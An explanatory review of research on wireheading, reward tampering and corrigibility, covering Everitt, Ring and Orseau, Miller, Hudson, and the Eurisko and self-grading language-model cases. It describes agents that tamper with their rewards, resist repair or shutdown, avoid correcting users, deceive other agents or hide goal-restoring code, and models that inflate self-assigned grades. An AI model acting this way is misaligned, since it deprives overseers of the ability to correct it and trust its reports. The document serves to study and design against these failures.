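The realistic agent has to know what each modification will do to it. If the chess agent thought the command only changed the colour of the board, it might type the command, as the ignorant agent might. Everitt and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption next, so that an agent would have to learn the effects of modifications from experience. That could be a problem, because an agent that learns what the command does by typing it no longer has its original goal.

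Theorem 16 also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. A realistic agent may adopt a successor that would play terribly in an opening it will never reach, which does no harm as long as the agent is right about what it will never reach.

The most important gap is tampering with percepts, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The chess agent's utility is its last reward, which comes from the chessboard program. If the agent can make the program give a reward of 1 at every step, its present utility function assigns 10 to the hack and 6 to honest play. The realistic agent therefore hacks the program. It also protects its utility function, because that function gives the hack its high value.

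A realistic agent also keeps following its initial utility function when that function is wrong or incomplete. Everitt and colleagues mention that it will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers intend its utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may want to turn the learning off, because, depending on how they set this up, it may judge the future by its current function. It may also remove a rule that makes it occasionally act at random, because random actions lower its expected utility, even if it needs them to find out that its picture of the world is mistaken.

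### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. One might hope that an agent that is almost perfect would lose almost nothing, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that it can lose everything. They study an "ε-optimizer", an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available. Their Theorem 7 states that after self-modification, the expected loss at step *t* can be as large as

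ε/γ^(*t*−1),

up to the maximum possible utility of 1/(1 − γ). The proof relies on discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ at step 1. If the agent can make errors of up to ε at step 1, it can accept any later loss that looks smaller than ε from there.

Suppose the chess agent tolerates an error of 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum value of 10. Dropping from 0.6 to 0.1 a step loses 5, valued from the moment the bad play starts. If the bad play starts at once, the loss exceeds the tolerance and the agent will refuse. If it starts at step 39, the loss valued at step 1 is only 0.9³⁸ × 5, or about 0.09, which is within the tolerance. The agent may therefore adopt a plan that includes fixing its utility at 1 just before step 39. The permitted loss grows from 0.1 at step 1 to about 1 at step 23, and by step 40 it exceeds 6, the full value of honest play.

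An agent that couldn't modify itself would not have this problem, because the same decision procedure would still choose its actions at step 39, and those choices would still be within 0.1 of the best. A self-modifying agent can replace itself with a successor whose errors have no such limit.

Short-sighted agents deteriorate faster. If the error is 1 per cent of the maximum, the permitted loss reaches the maximum at step 45 with a discount factor of 0.9, and at step 460 with a discount factor of 0.99.

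The bound also applies only on average, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. Tětek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may see a rare observation at the first step, with probability ε(1 − γ), or 1 in 100 with the numbers above. The agent can adopt a successor that behaves perfectly after the common observation and as badly as possible after the rare one. If the rare one occurs, it loses up to 9 of the possible 10 straight away, but the expected loss is only 0.09. (Their text attaches the bad behaviour to the common observation, but the arithmetic works only for the rare one.)

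Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimizers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little patience. In each case, the maximum possible loss does not grow over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 out of 10, and an error of 0.01 in the beliefs causes a loss of at most about 1.65. These agents always choose the successor they believe is best, so their successors inherit the original error without adding to it.

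These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will get this bad. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. It is unclear whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more careful. The researchers suspect that this knowledge would not necessarily help in their model, because the agent would be prone to the same errors when reasoning about its errors.

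How much the result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If a game at step 40 is really worth less than 2 per cent of a game now under the agent's original goal, the agent has lost very little by its own standards. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Someone who wants a program to play good chess presumably wants it to do so next year too, so for them the deterioration is a failure.

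### Would real minds wirehead?

Yampolskiy describes a consensus among researchers that an agent able to predict the consequences of modifying itself will choose not to wirehead. He disagrees and considers the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability.

Yampolskiy disputes an example of Yudkowsky's in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy objects that the example assumes Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. A real agent would have to analyse the pill's composition and predict its effect on its own body, and he considers a perfect prediction almost impossible. He imagines an agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon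 as it was turned on.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because very few of those trillions of decisions would be about modifying the reward function, and some wrong decisions, such as rejecting a good change, would not be unsafe. An agent can also reject changes it can't fully analyse, just as Gandhi can refuse a pill he can't identify. But an agent that rejects all such changes may never improve much, so a self-improving system will have to accept some risk. If each change it accepts has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goal, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping that goal through 100 changes. To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping it through a million changes, the system would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

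Tětek and colleagues' finding that wrong beliefs do limited damage doesn't really address Yampolskiy's point. In their model, the agent can be wrong about what it will observe, but it still knows exactly which policy it is installing. An agent that misjudges the pill doesn't understand the policy it is installing. That seems closer to choosing a bad successor, which is the kind of error that can grow.

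Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realize that its "overall meta-goal is to pursue goal fulfilment in general", and may then switch to goals that are easier to fulfil. This fits a hedonistic agent, which wants to score highly by whatever standard it has at the time, but not a realistic agent. A realistic agent might notice that it always pursues its goal, but noticing this doesn't give it a new goal of having fulfilled goals, so it gains no reason to switch to easier ones.

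Tomasik (2014) is more optimistic, though he calls his argument speculative. He thinks many agents will avoid wireheading because they are either too stupid to work out how to do it or clever enough to see that it would hurt their present goals. A simple learner may still stumble on the equivalent of a drug, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb, but he expects it to get stuck there and accomplish little. He suggests that whether a cleverer agent wireheads depends mainly on whether it evaluates an action with the utility function it has before the action or the one it would have afterwards. Two years later, Everitt and colleagues formalised essentially the same distinction, between realistic and hedonistic agents.

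An agent could fall between Tomasik's two groups if it were clever enough to find the command that fixes its utility at 1 but not clever enough to predict what it would do afterwards. He allows for this, saying that an AI might wirehead by accident, through a bad belief update or a self-modification that unexpectedly corrupts its goals. Since any AI that wants to get smarter will have to alter its own reasoning, he recommends that it evaluate every proposed change with its unmodified beliefs and utility function. This removes the incentive to wirehead, but the evaluation can still be wrong, which is Yampolskiy's complaint. The two therefore disagree less than they appear to, mainly about how often a capable system would misjudge a change to itself, and neither has data on that. Tomasik adds that he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves, and that this may be more common than his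 reasoning suggests.

They also explain human behaviour differently. Tomasik thinks people would turn down Nozick's experience machine because they care about more than their own happiness. He illustrates this with a utility function that gives a person's own happiness a weight of 1, the happiness of two children and a brother 0.5 each, a spouse's 0.3 and a best friend's 0.1. The weights for other people add up to 1.9. If the machine raised the user's happiness by 1 but lowered each of the others' by 0.6, the loss of 1.14 would outweigh the gain of 1, so the user would do better to stay out.

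Yampolskiy starts with people who take drugs. He thinks they wirehead because humans have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so someone without a real goal has no reason not to wirehead. He considers people with a cause they would never give up "essentially wirehead proof", and people who lose an important goal, for example when their child dies, more vulnerable. He offers little evidence for this, and plenty of committed people have become addicts. Still, his account fits the upload fairly well, because the upload rewrites itself after its friends die.

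An upload would also lack a protection that Tomasik believes ordinary people have, which is that they can't change their beliefs by willpower. He says the brain has no wiring from its control centres to the connections that store beliefs, so someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that he is relaxing on a beach. An upload that could edit its own software could adopt that belief, and could change its desires in the same way. It would still have a human's mixed motives, so it might make harmful changes to itself that humans can't make.

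### When a new goal serves the old one

A mind that judges changes by its present goal may still decide to change that goal if other minds are watching. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do this. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They argue that the thesis fails in some environments because a more intelligent system will find more reasons to adjust its goal.

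One proposed list of three conditions probably covers most cases in which an AGI would choose to change its utility function. The AGI expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Theorem 16 does not apply here, because it assumes that an agent's percepts do not depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails when an opponent can inspect the agent's goals.

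In their basic example, an AGI wants Alice to play "Nice" and promises her a reward if she does. The AGI gains 10 units of utility if she plays Nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI would rather keep the 3. Alice knows this, so she plays "Mean" and the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 7. It would get the full 10 by deceiving Alice into thinking it had changed, so she needs evidence that would be hard to fake.

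An AGI might also rewrite its goals to change how other agents treat it. An AGI that has to split $100 with another agent could make itself hate any share below $80, and the other agent would probably give in. Two AGIs that both did this would get nothing. An AGI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. If a paperclip maximizer, an AGI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, expects to meet hostile agents, it could visibly make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* presents the related idea of adding a meaningless extra goal so that threats target it instead of anything the agent originally cared about.

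Being unable to lie can be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell. An AGI that can't lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that a castle is weak. Suppose the AGI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An AGI that can't lie then loses 5 on average, whereas one that everyone knows can lie always loses 2.

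None of these changes is wireheading, since each is supposed to help achieve the original goal. Miller and colleagues think wireheading by rewriting one's utility function contradicts this logic. They say that if an AGI raises the number in its internal register of success, maximizing that number was its real goal all along. This argument works for Omohundro's robot but is less convincing for an agent that alters its goal by mistake, or for an upload whose wishes conflict.

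A series of sensible changes can also destroy the original goal. In one example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared utility function, the many extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants paperclips gone, although it judged each change correctly by the goal it had at the time.

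The AGI could have protected itself by adding a condition to the first change, so that it would never again accept a utility function that was worse by its original one. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might add such a condition to every change, and so accept only changes that are no worse by any of its past utility functions. But the thumbtack maximizer would have less reason to trust an ally that could easily drop its new fondness for thumbtacks. Other agents might also suspect the AGI of hiding a program that will restore its old goal later. The AGI itself might have to search for such a program, because its past self had a motive to plant one and could have erased the memory of doing so.

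Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on AGIs to rewrite their own goals to be greatest when many of them compete for the resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, the slightly less competitive ones die, and they do not coordinate. Suppose each gives a fraction *p* of its utility function to being an attractive partner or a dangerous enemy, and the rest to its original goal. If a higher *p* brings more resources, any AGI that keeps its *p* lower will lose out to one that raises it, and *p* will approach 1 for all the survivors. They would all be better off if they agreed to cap *p*, but each could cheat by secretly raising its own *p* and showing the change only to a neighbour it wanted to impress.

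## Why a wireheaded mind may not want to be repaired

Somebody who notices that a chess agent has stopped trying to win, or that an upload is talking to a dead friend, may offer to undo the change. But Sotala warns that a wireheaded mind "may no longer want to fix its broken state". He doesn't explain why, and the reason depends on whether the mind has corrupted its beliefs, its goal or its progress measure.

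### False beliefs

The upload that believes Anna is alive still wants her to be alive, but as far as it can tell, she is. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it is deluded. A repair would be worth 10 to it if it is deluded, but the time and trouble would take away 0.05 either way. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which is less than 0.05, so the upload declines. It would accept only if it thought the chance of being deluded was above 0.05/10, or 0.5 per cent.

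The upload reasons correctly, but from a false belief. A mind that had never deluded itself would also turn down the offer if given the same figures, and it would be right to.

To raise its suspicion from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the upload needs evidence about five times as likely if it is deluded as if it isn't. A friend's puzzled remark about a funeral could be enough. Any reliable check that lowered its utility by less than about 0.01, such as searching the death notices, would also be worth making. But neither helps if the upload has set the probability of Anna's death to zero, or if it alters its percepts so that it never takes in the remark or the notice.

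The repair may even look like an attack. If an upload is sure that Anna is alive, an offer to make it believe she is dead seems like an offer of a delusion.

### A replaced goal

The chess agent that has fixed its utility at 1 may know every relevant fact, including that it used to care about winning. As before, suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and honest play is worth 0.6 per step, measured by its original goal.

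A realistic agent in this state values repair and no repair equally, at 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. A hedonistic agent judges the repair by the utility function it would have afterwards. It assigns 10 to staying as it is and 10 × 0.6 = 6 to being repaired, so it refuses, and would give up anything worth less than 4 to avoid the repair.

A realistic agent that understood the command would not type it, so it could reach this state only by accident or through somebody else's interference. The hedonistic agent would type it on purpose, and it is also the agent that would refuse repair. Forcing the repair on it would not help for long, because it would compare 6 with 10 again and retype the command. To prevent that, somebody would also have to fix the bug in the text interface or change how the agent values its future.

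The realistic agent is indifferent only because its new utility function assigns every outcome the same value. If an accident had made the agent value losing, it would refuse repair, since the repaired agent would try to win.

### A false progress measure

Suppose the register in Omohundro's robot shows 900 wins when the robot has won only 90 games, and the robot knows this. If its goal is to win games, the register is only a way to keep track of wins, and the robot has the same reason to correct it as a driver has to fix a broken fuel gauge. But if its goal is a high number in the register, correcting it would lower that number by 810, so the robot has a reason to leave the error in place even though it knows the true score.

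Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is in the second position. It uses the delusion box to fake only its reward, and may even know the true reward. Telling it about the deception cannot persuade it to leave this state, because it already knows. They write that, from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job".

### When indifference turns into resistance

An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can still want to avoid losing it. Suppose it receives 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.9, and runs a 1 per cent risk at each step that somebody will delete it. Its expected total is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.17, instead of 10. Removing the risk would add about 0.83 to that total, and no other improvement would add anything.

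Ring and Orseau describe the extreme case, a survival agent, whose only remaining concern is to keep running. They place the agent's program inside its environment, which can read and rewrite it. The survival agent gets a utility of 1 at each step when its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box will behave in exactly the same way under two special conditions:

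- The only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- The agent can fake its reward without losing any information about the world.

The agent sets its reward to 1 while its own program runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. Because the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's program is intact, the agent has the same utility as the survival agent, and therefore the same best plan. This argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, though a learning agent is expected to eventually behave similarly.

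This conclusion depends heavily on the replacement program being the simpleton. If the program left the box reporting 1, the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to prevent the replacement. A real repair would probably give the agent a reason to resist, but a weaker one than the simpleton does, because it would disconnect the box and still let the agent earn honest rewards. With the chess agent's numbers, the agent would lose 4 in reward from the repair, compared with 10 from the simpleton.

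Agents that have to overwrite their observations are more vulnerable, because they can't watch for threats while the delusion box is feeding them false observations. Ring and Orseau think a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. Otherwise it might pursue its goal honestly, unless that was too dangerous. Such an agent is probably most dangerous before it deludes itself and easiest to repair afterwards, when it can't see anyone approaching. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, since it needs its intelligence to learn, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

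A survival agent may also stop exploring. In one example, whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless. An agent that had once been switched off briefly for maintenance might permanently avoid the technicians.

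Everitt and colleagues are less definite about what happens when an agent rewrites its utility function. In their worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards and is hard to stop. They describe computer viruses as very simple survival agents. But they say an agent might also not care whether it is shut down, and they don't say which outcome to expect. They remark that once the chess agent has typed its command, it only has to make sure that nobody reverses it, but their model includes nobody who could.

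Whether a wireheaded agent resists shutdown may depend on how it scores the steps after the shutdown. If those steps count as 0, the chess agent loses its entire 10 when it is shut down, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. If its new function returns 1 for those steps too, it loses nothing.

### Goal protection after the goal has changed

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the goal protection that Omohundro described "goal-content integrity". The argument for it does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival in one sense. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy continues to pursue its goal.

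A mind's tendency to preserve its goals protects the original goal only until wireheading changes it. After that, the tendency protects the new goal, because the argument for preserving goals refers only to the goals a mind has now. A copy of a wireheaded agent might therefore resist repair on behalf of the other copies, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an agent that is supposed to gather diamonds but whose reward function favours rocks from the start. If the agent walks past a user in the grid, the user corrects the function. A realistic agent foresees that it would then stop gathering rocks, so it avoids the user. It avoids wireheading for the same reason, leaving alone the tiles that would let it alter the function itself.

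Another agent in the paper plans as though it will go on pursuing its current reward function whatever happens. This is essentially the mistake that left the ignorant agent open to damage, but here it means the agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* concludes that the choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

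Even an agent that accepts shutdown may protect its goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes such an agent, which makes cars. It will edit its reward function if the new version leads to equally good choices, but not if its successor would choose differently and score worse on the original function. It also has an incentive to block physical processes that could corrupt the function. If the function were corrupted anyway, the agent would presumably have the same incentive to protect the corrupted version.

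Bostrom, like Omohundro and Miller and colleagues, allows for exceptions to goal protection, and three of his could make repair possible:

- A wireheaded agent that needed other agents' trust might accept repair to get it.
- Other agents could offer it something in return for restoring its old goals. A survival agent might agree if they guaranteed that it would keep running.
- An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. An upload that had deleted its attachment to Anna might still want to be a loyal friend.

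### Keeping a record of the earlier mind

Other people can repair a mind without its cooperation if they have a record of its earlier state. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" for AI systems because he expected an advanced AI whose goals had gone wrong to hide the fact. If the hardware is deterministic and the recorder stores every external input and code change with its exact timing, engineers can rerun the AI and reconstruct its state at any past moment. An AI that decides to hide its new goal must form that intention at some moment, and investigators can search for that moment indefinitely, using any tools developed later.

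The recorder has to be running before the AI can alter its own code. It should write to storage that nobody can change, and collect its data before the AI can tamper with it. Checking the AI's whole history takes as much computing power as the AI has used since it began, so Yudkowsky thought only very well-funded projects could afford it. Weekly snapshots would be cheaper but might miss the moment of decision. He also suggested that a cooperative AI could help build a system that recorded the AI's thoughts in readable form before the AI could hide them.

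For a wireheaded mind, such a record could show when the change happened and what the original goal was, but it would not prevent a relapse. If engineers restored the chess agent to the moment before it typed the command and gave it the same inputs, it would type the command again. An upload restored from an old snapshot would still be grieving, and would also forget everything it had learned and everyone it had met since.

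Yudkowsky also mentions keeping versions of an original AI, with its original goals, to spot problems in its descendants. An old chess agent would quickly notice that its successor had stopped trying to win. It might be much less useful for judging a successor whose play was too advanced for it to understand.

### Goals that allow for correction

A designer can also try to build a goal that makes the mind willing to accept correction. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose programmer tells it to love its parents. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and it refuses to revise this goal because that would mean fewer copies. A second version has the goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goal system, so it plans to rewire his brain, which amounts to wireheading him. A third version treats his words as evidence of what he meant and accepts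 the correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest into copies of him. The last version knows that it has misunderstood goals before, so it checks with him before acting.

Yudkowsky wants an AI to recognize that its current goals might be wrong or incomplete. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a similar agent, which treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward function. In the diamond example, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can. It might not do so if a false belief had made it distrust the user. The paper also mentions that the agent's desire for information might lead it to forcibly interrogate the user.

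A goal or agent is called corrigible if it lets people correct it, though definitions differ. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the requirements Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 included that an agent tend to repair broken safety measures. Elliott Thornley's narrower definition requires only that an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, and that it neither prevent nor cause the button press. An agent that met the narrower definition might do nothing about its own false progress measure, but people could still switch it off and fix it.

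Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to add corrigibility to an existing goal. Here, a goal is corrigible if the possibility of an update through proper channels never changes which actions are best. The construction has four steps:

1. For each action, the agent immediately receives a reward equal to the long-term value that the original goal predicts for it. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, but the prediction takes later consequences into account.
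2. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject updates. Rejecting them is free, so paying to block them in some other way would be a waste.
3. The prediction always assumes that the agent rejects updates, even if it accepts them. Accepting therefore doesn't lower its reward.
4. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The reward for an action is therefore its predicted value if the agent rejects updates, plus δ if the agent accepts them. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, a human will want to stop the agent, unplugging the off-switch costs 1, and δ is 0.5.

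| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and obey stop requests | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch and ignore stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and obey stop requests | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by doing its task and obeying. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not value avoiding updates for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as before until an update arrives, provided its goal doesn't otherwise affect what happens around it.

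The method deals with two of the obstacles to repair. The agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so altering its goal or beliefs comes too late to increase that reward, and later rewards don't affect its choices. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the agent's predictions are accurate. A deluded chess agent that thinks it is winning every game still does better by accepting updates, even if it sees nothing to correct.

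Hudson tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles that could each shut it down, one through a proper signal and the other through an improper one. The agent could press buttons to disable the tiles. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the proper shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in the two settings where it could occur. These rates are about as high as possible, since the tile sent its signal only 90 per cent of the time. Agents with the other designs, including one with a large reward for accepting shutdown, accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs.

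In the other world, the agent collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit could trigger an update to its goal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for updating accepted in 96 per cent of cases when fruit was plentiful, but in 74 per cent when it was scarce.

Agents that could not reject updates found other ways to avoid them. When fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruit, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. In the shutdown experiment, they usually disabled the tile. Preventing an agent from rejecting updates therefore works much less well than removing its reason to avoid them.

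These results are encouraging, but the tasks were tiny and did not involve language models. Hudson notes that the transformed goal doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if the agent loses nothing by blocking them. People also have to know what to correct, and the agent may do lasting damage before they act. The protection must also be in place before it is needed. If an accident replaced the transformed goal with a function that always returned 1, the bonus for accepting updates would disappear.

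A mind might also be willing to accept correction but unable to learn from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call this "structural incorrigibility". In their simplest example, an agent learns from both task reward and human correction, but repeatedly edits its learning rule to give correction less and less weight. If each edit halved that weight, ten edits would reduce it to about a thousandth of the original. The agent could remain good at its task, so ordinary tests might not reveal the problem.

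An agent might also lose concepts, such as deception or consent, that it needs to understand a correction. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some of the agent's capacity for future correction so that ordinary optimization can't use it up. They support the argument with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated it in deployed systems. Restoring an earlier snapshot could still work on an agent that has lost these concepts, because the agent would not have to learn anything.

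### By whose standard is the mind broken?

The deluded upload still has the goal it has failed to achieve, so anyone who corrects its beliefs is helping it with that goal, although the correction will also bring back its distress.

When a mind has replaced its goal, whether it is doing well depends on which goal is used to judge it. The chess agent is doing badly by its original goal and perfectly by its present one, and it could know everything about chess and about itself without finding a reason to change back. Everitt and colleagues measure such an agent's performance by its first utility function, but they assume that this function captures what the designers want, and the rock-gathering agent shows that it may not. That agent has kept its original goal and is not wireheading, yet its designers have good reason to correct it. An agent's refusal to change is therefore not enough to show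 that it has wireheaded.

For an artificial agent, the designers' purpose can at least explain why they want to intervene. An upload has no designer, and people's goals change for many reasons. Bostrom notes that humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. An upload that came to care less about Anna over many years would not need repair just because its earlier self would have disapproved.

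The harder case is an upload that deliberately deletes its attachment to Anna. Its earlier self loved her, but also chose the deletion. Restoring the attachment against the upload's present wishes would bring back a grief that both versions wanted to end. Restoring it would be easier to justify if the edit had also made the upload neglect its living friends, which its earlier self may not have intended. Before making the edit, the upload could give someone it trusted permission to restore the attachment under certain conditions. If the upload later objected, that person would still have to decide which version's wishes to follow.

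## What has been observed in AI systems

Programs have raised their own measures of success without doing their tasks since at least the early 1980s, and they can do this without planning to. If developers generate many versions of a program and select those with the highest scores, a version that inflates its score will survive even if the inflation began by accident. Training can also turn inflation into a habit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour happened to come before a high reward. Evidence that a system inflated its score deliberately would have to show that it foresaw the effect of the change and made the change for that reason.

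A system can also falsely report success without believing it, so an inflated score alone doesn't show that the system is deluded in the way the upload is.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, Lenat's discovery program, worked in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the program's other knowledge, so Eurisko could edit them and write new ones. Each heuristic had a rating called its worth.

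In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes H59, one of the first heuristics the Eurisko program wrote. Its worth quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat couldn't see what H59 was doing so well, so he monitored it carefully and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He finally put a small amount of code in a "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify.

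H59's survival looks like a selection effect. Eurisko produced heuristics by varying old ones, recorded how they performed and dropped those that did badly. H59's record looked excellent, so Eurisko kept it. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that any part of the program predicted this. If H59's worth counts as Eurisko's belief about how useful H59 was, that belief was false, and for a while it misled Lenat too.

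Yampolskiy quotes Lenat on a second case. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko need only have adopted this new standard and followed it, although Lenat writes that it would "decide" to shut itself off. This required no false belief, because Eurisko really was making no errors. It had replaced its goal, as the chess agent does when it fixes its utility at 1, though Eurisko's new goal still had some connection to good work.

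Eurisko's best-known success looks similar but was not wireheading. In 1981, Eurisko helped Lenat design a fleet that won a war-game tournament, partly by exploiting flaws in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The designs would have been useless in a real navy, but they achieved the actual goal, which was to win the tournament.

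### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting studied a much simpler way to inflate a score. They let a language model grade its own answers and used the grades as its reward. The model could inflate its reward only by writing a higher number, since it could not edit its code or tamper with a sensor. Training then made the model more or less likely to write such numbers.

They first worked out when inflating the grade is better than doing the task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that three conditions hold:

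- Some action always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the true state of the world.
- No action that focuses on the task produces an expected reward above *r*, which is less than 1.
- The action that produces the reward of 1 is always available.

An agent that always takes this action gets a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that does the task once and then does whatever pays best gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

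1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*,

which is always positive. If *r* is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, inflating the grade every time is worth 10, doing the task once is worth at most 9.8, and doing it every time is worth at most 8. Changing γ does not change the cost of a single honest step, so making the agent more patient doesn't remove the incentive.

This result applies to an agent that has already found the best policy. It does not show that a model will find that policy during training, so Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks:

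- **Sentiment:** decide whether a film review is positive or negative.
- **Arithmetic:** solve single-digit problems, with credit only for an exact answer.
- **Summarization:** summarize a news article in one sentence. The external score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

Each model was trained in three experimental arms. In the *Control* arm, the reward was the external score and the model did not grade itself. In the *Honest* arm, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the *Selfgrade* arm, the model's grade was its reward. The Honest and Selfgrade arms used the same prompts, so a difference in how much the models inflated their grades should come from their control over the reward.

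Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the two arms with grading, the model wrote an answer and then a grade. Training made both the answer and the grade more likely if the reward was higher than a running average of recent rewards, and less likely otherwise.

On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting detected the inflation by comparing the grades with an external score that the model could not influence. Someone who saw only the Selfgrade rewards would have concluded that training was going very well.

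Inflation is the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summarization, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade arm and 0.55 in the Honest arm, so separating the grade from the reward removed only about two-fifths of the inflation. Some of that reduction may also come from better summaries rather than lower self-grades. If the Honest models had an external score of about 0.20, like Llama in the Control arm, better summaries would account for about 0.15 of the 0.37 reduction.

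The separation worked better on the other tasks. In the Honest arm, inflation was close to zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic. In the Selfgrade arm, it was about 0.20 on sentiment.

The use of ROUGE scores may partly explain the remaining inflation on summarization. A good summary that uses different words from the reference can get a low ROUGE score, so a model that grades it highly is not necessarily overconfident. This doesn't explain the difference between the Honest and Selfgrade arms, because Africa and Ting used the same score for both.

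They suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work is less certain to be rewarded there. Their formal result is consistent with this. If the best honest score is about 0.20, a model gains about 0.80 at each step by inflating its grade, whereas a model that gets nearly every sum right has little to gain.

Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade arm while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a capable model may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward that add up. But in this arm a correct answer earned a reward only if it led the model to write a higher grade. Mistral may have kept an ability it already had, since single-digit arithmetic is easy and the training did little to make it worse.

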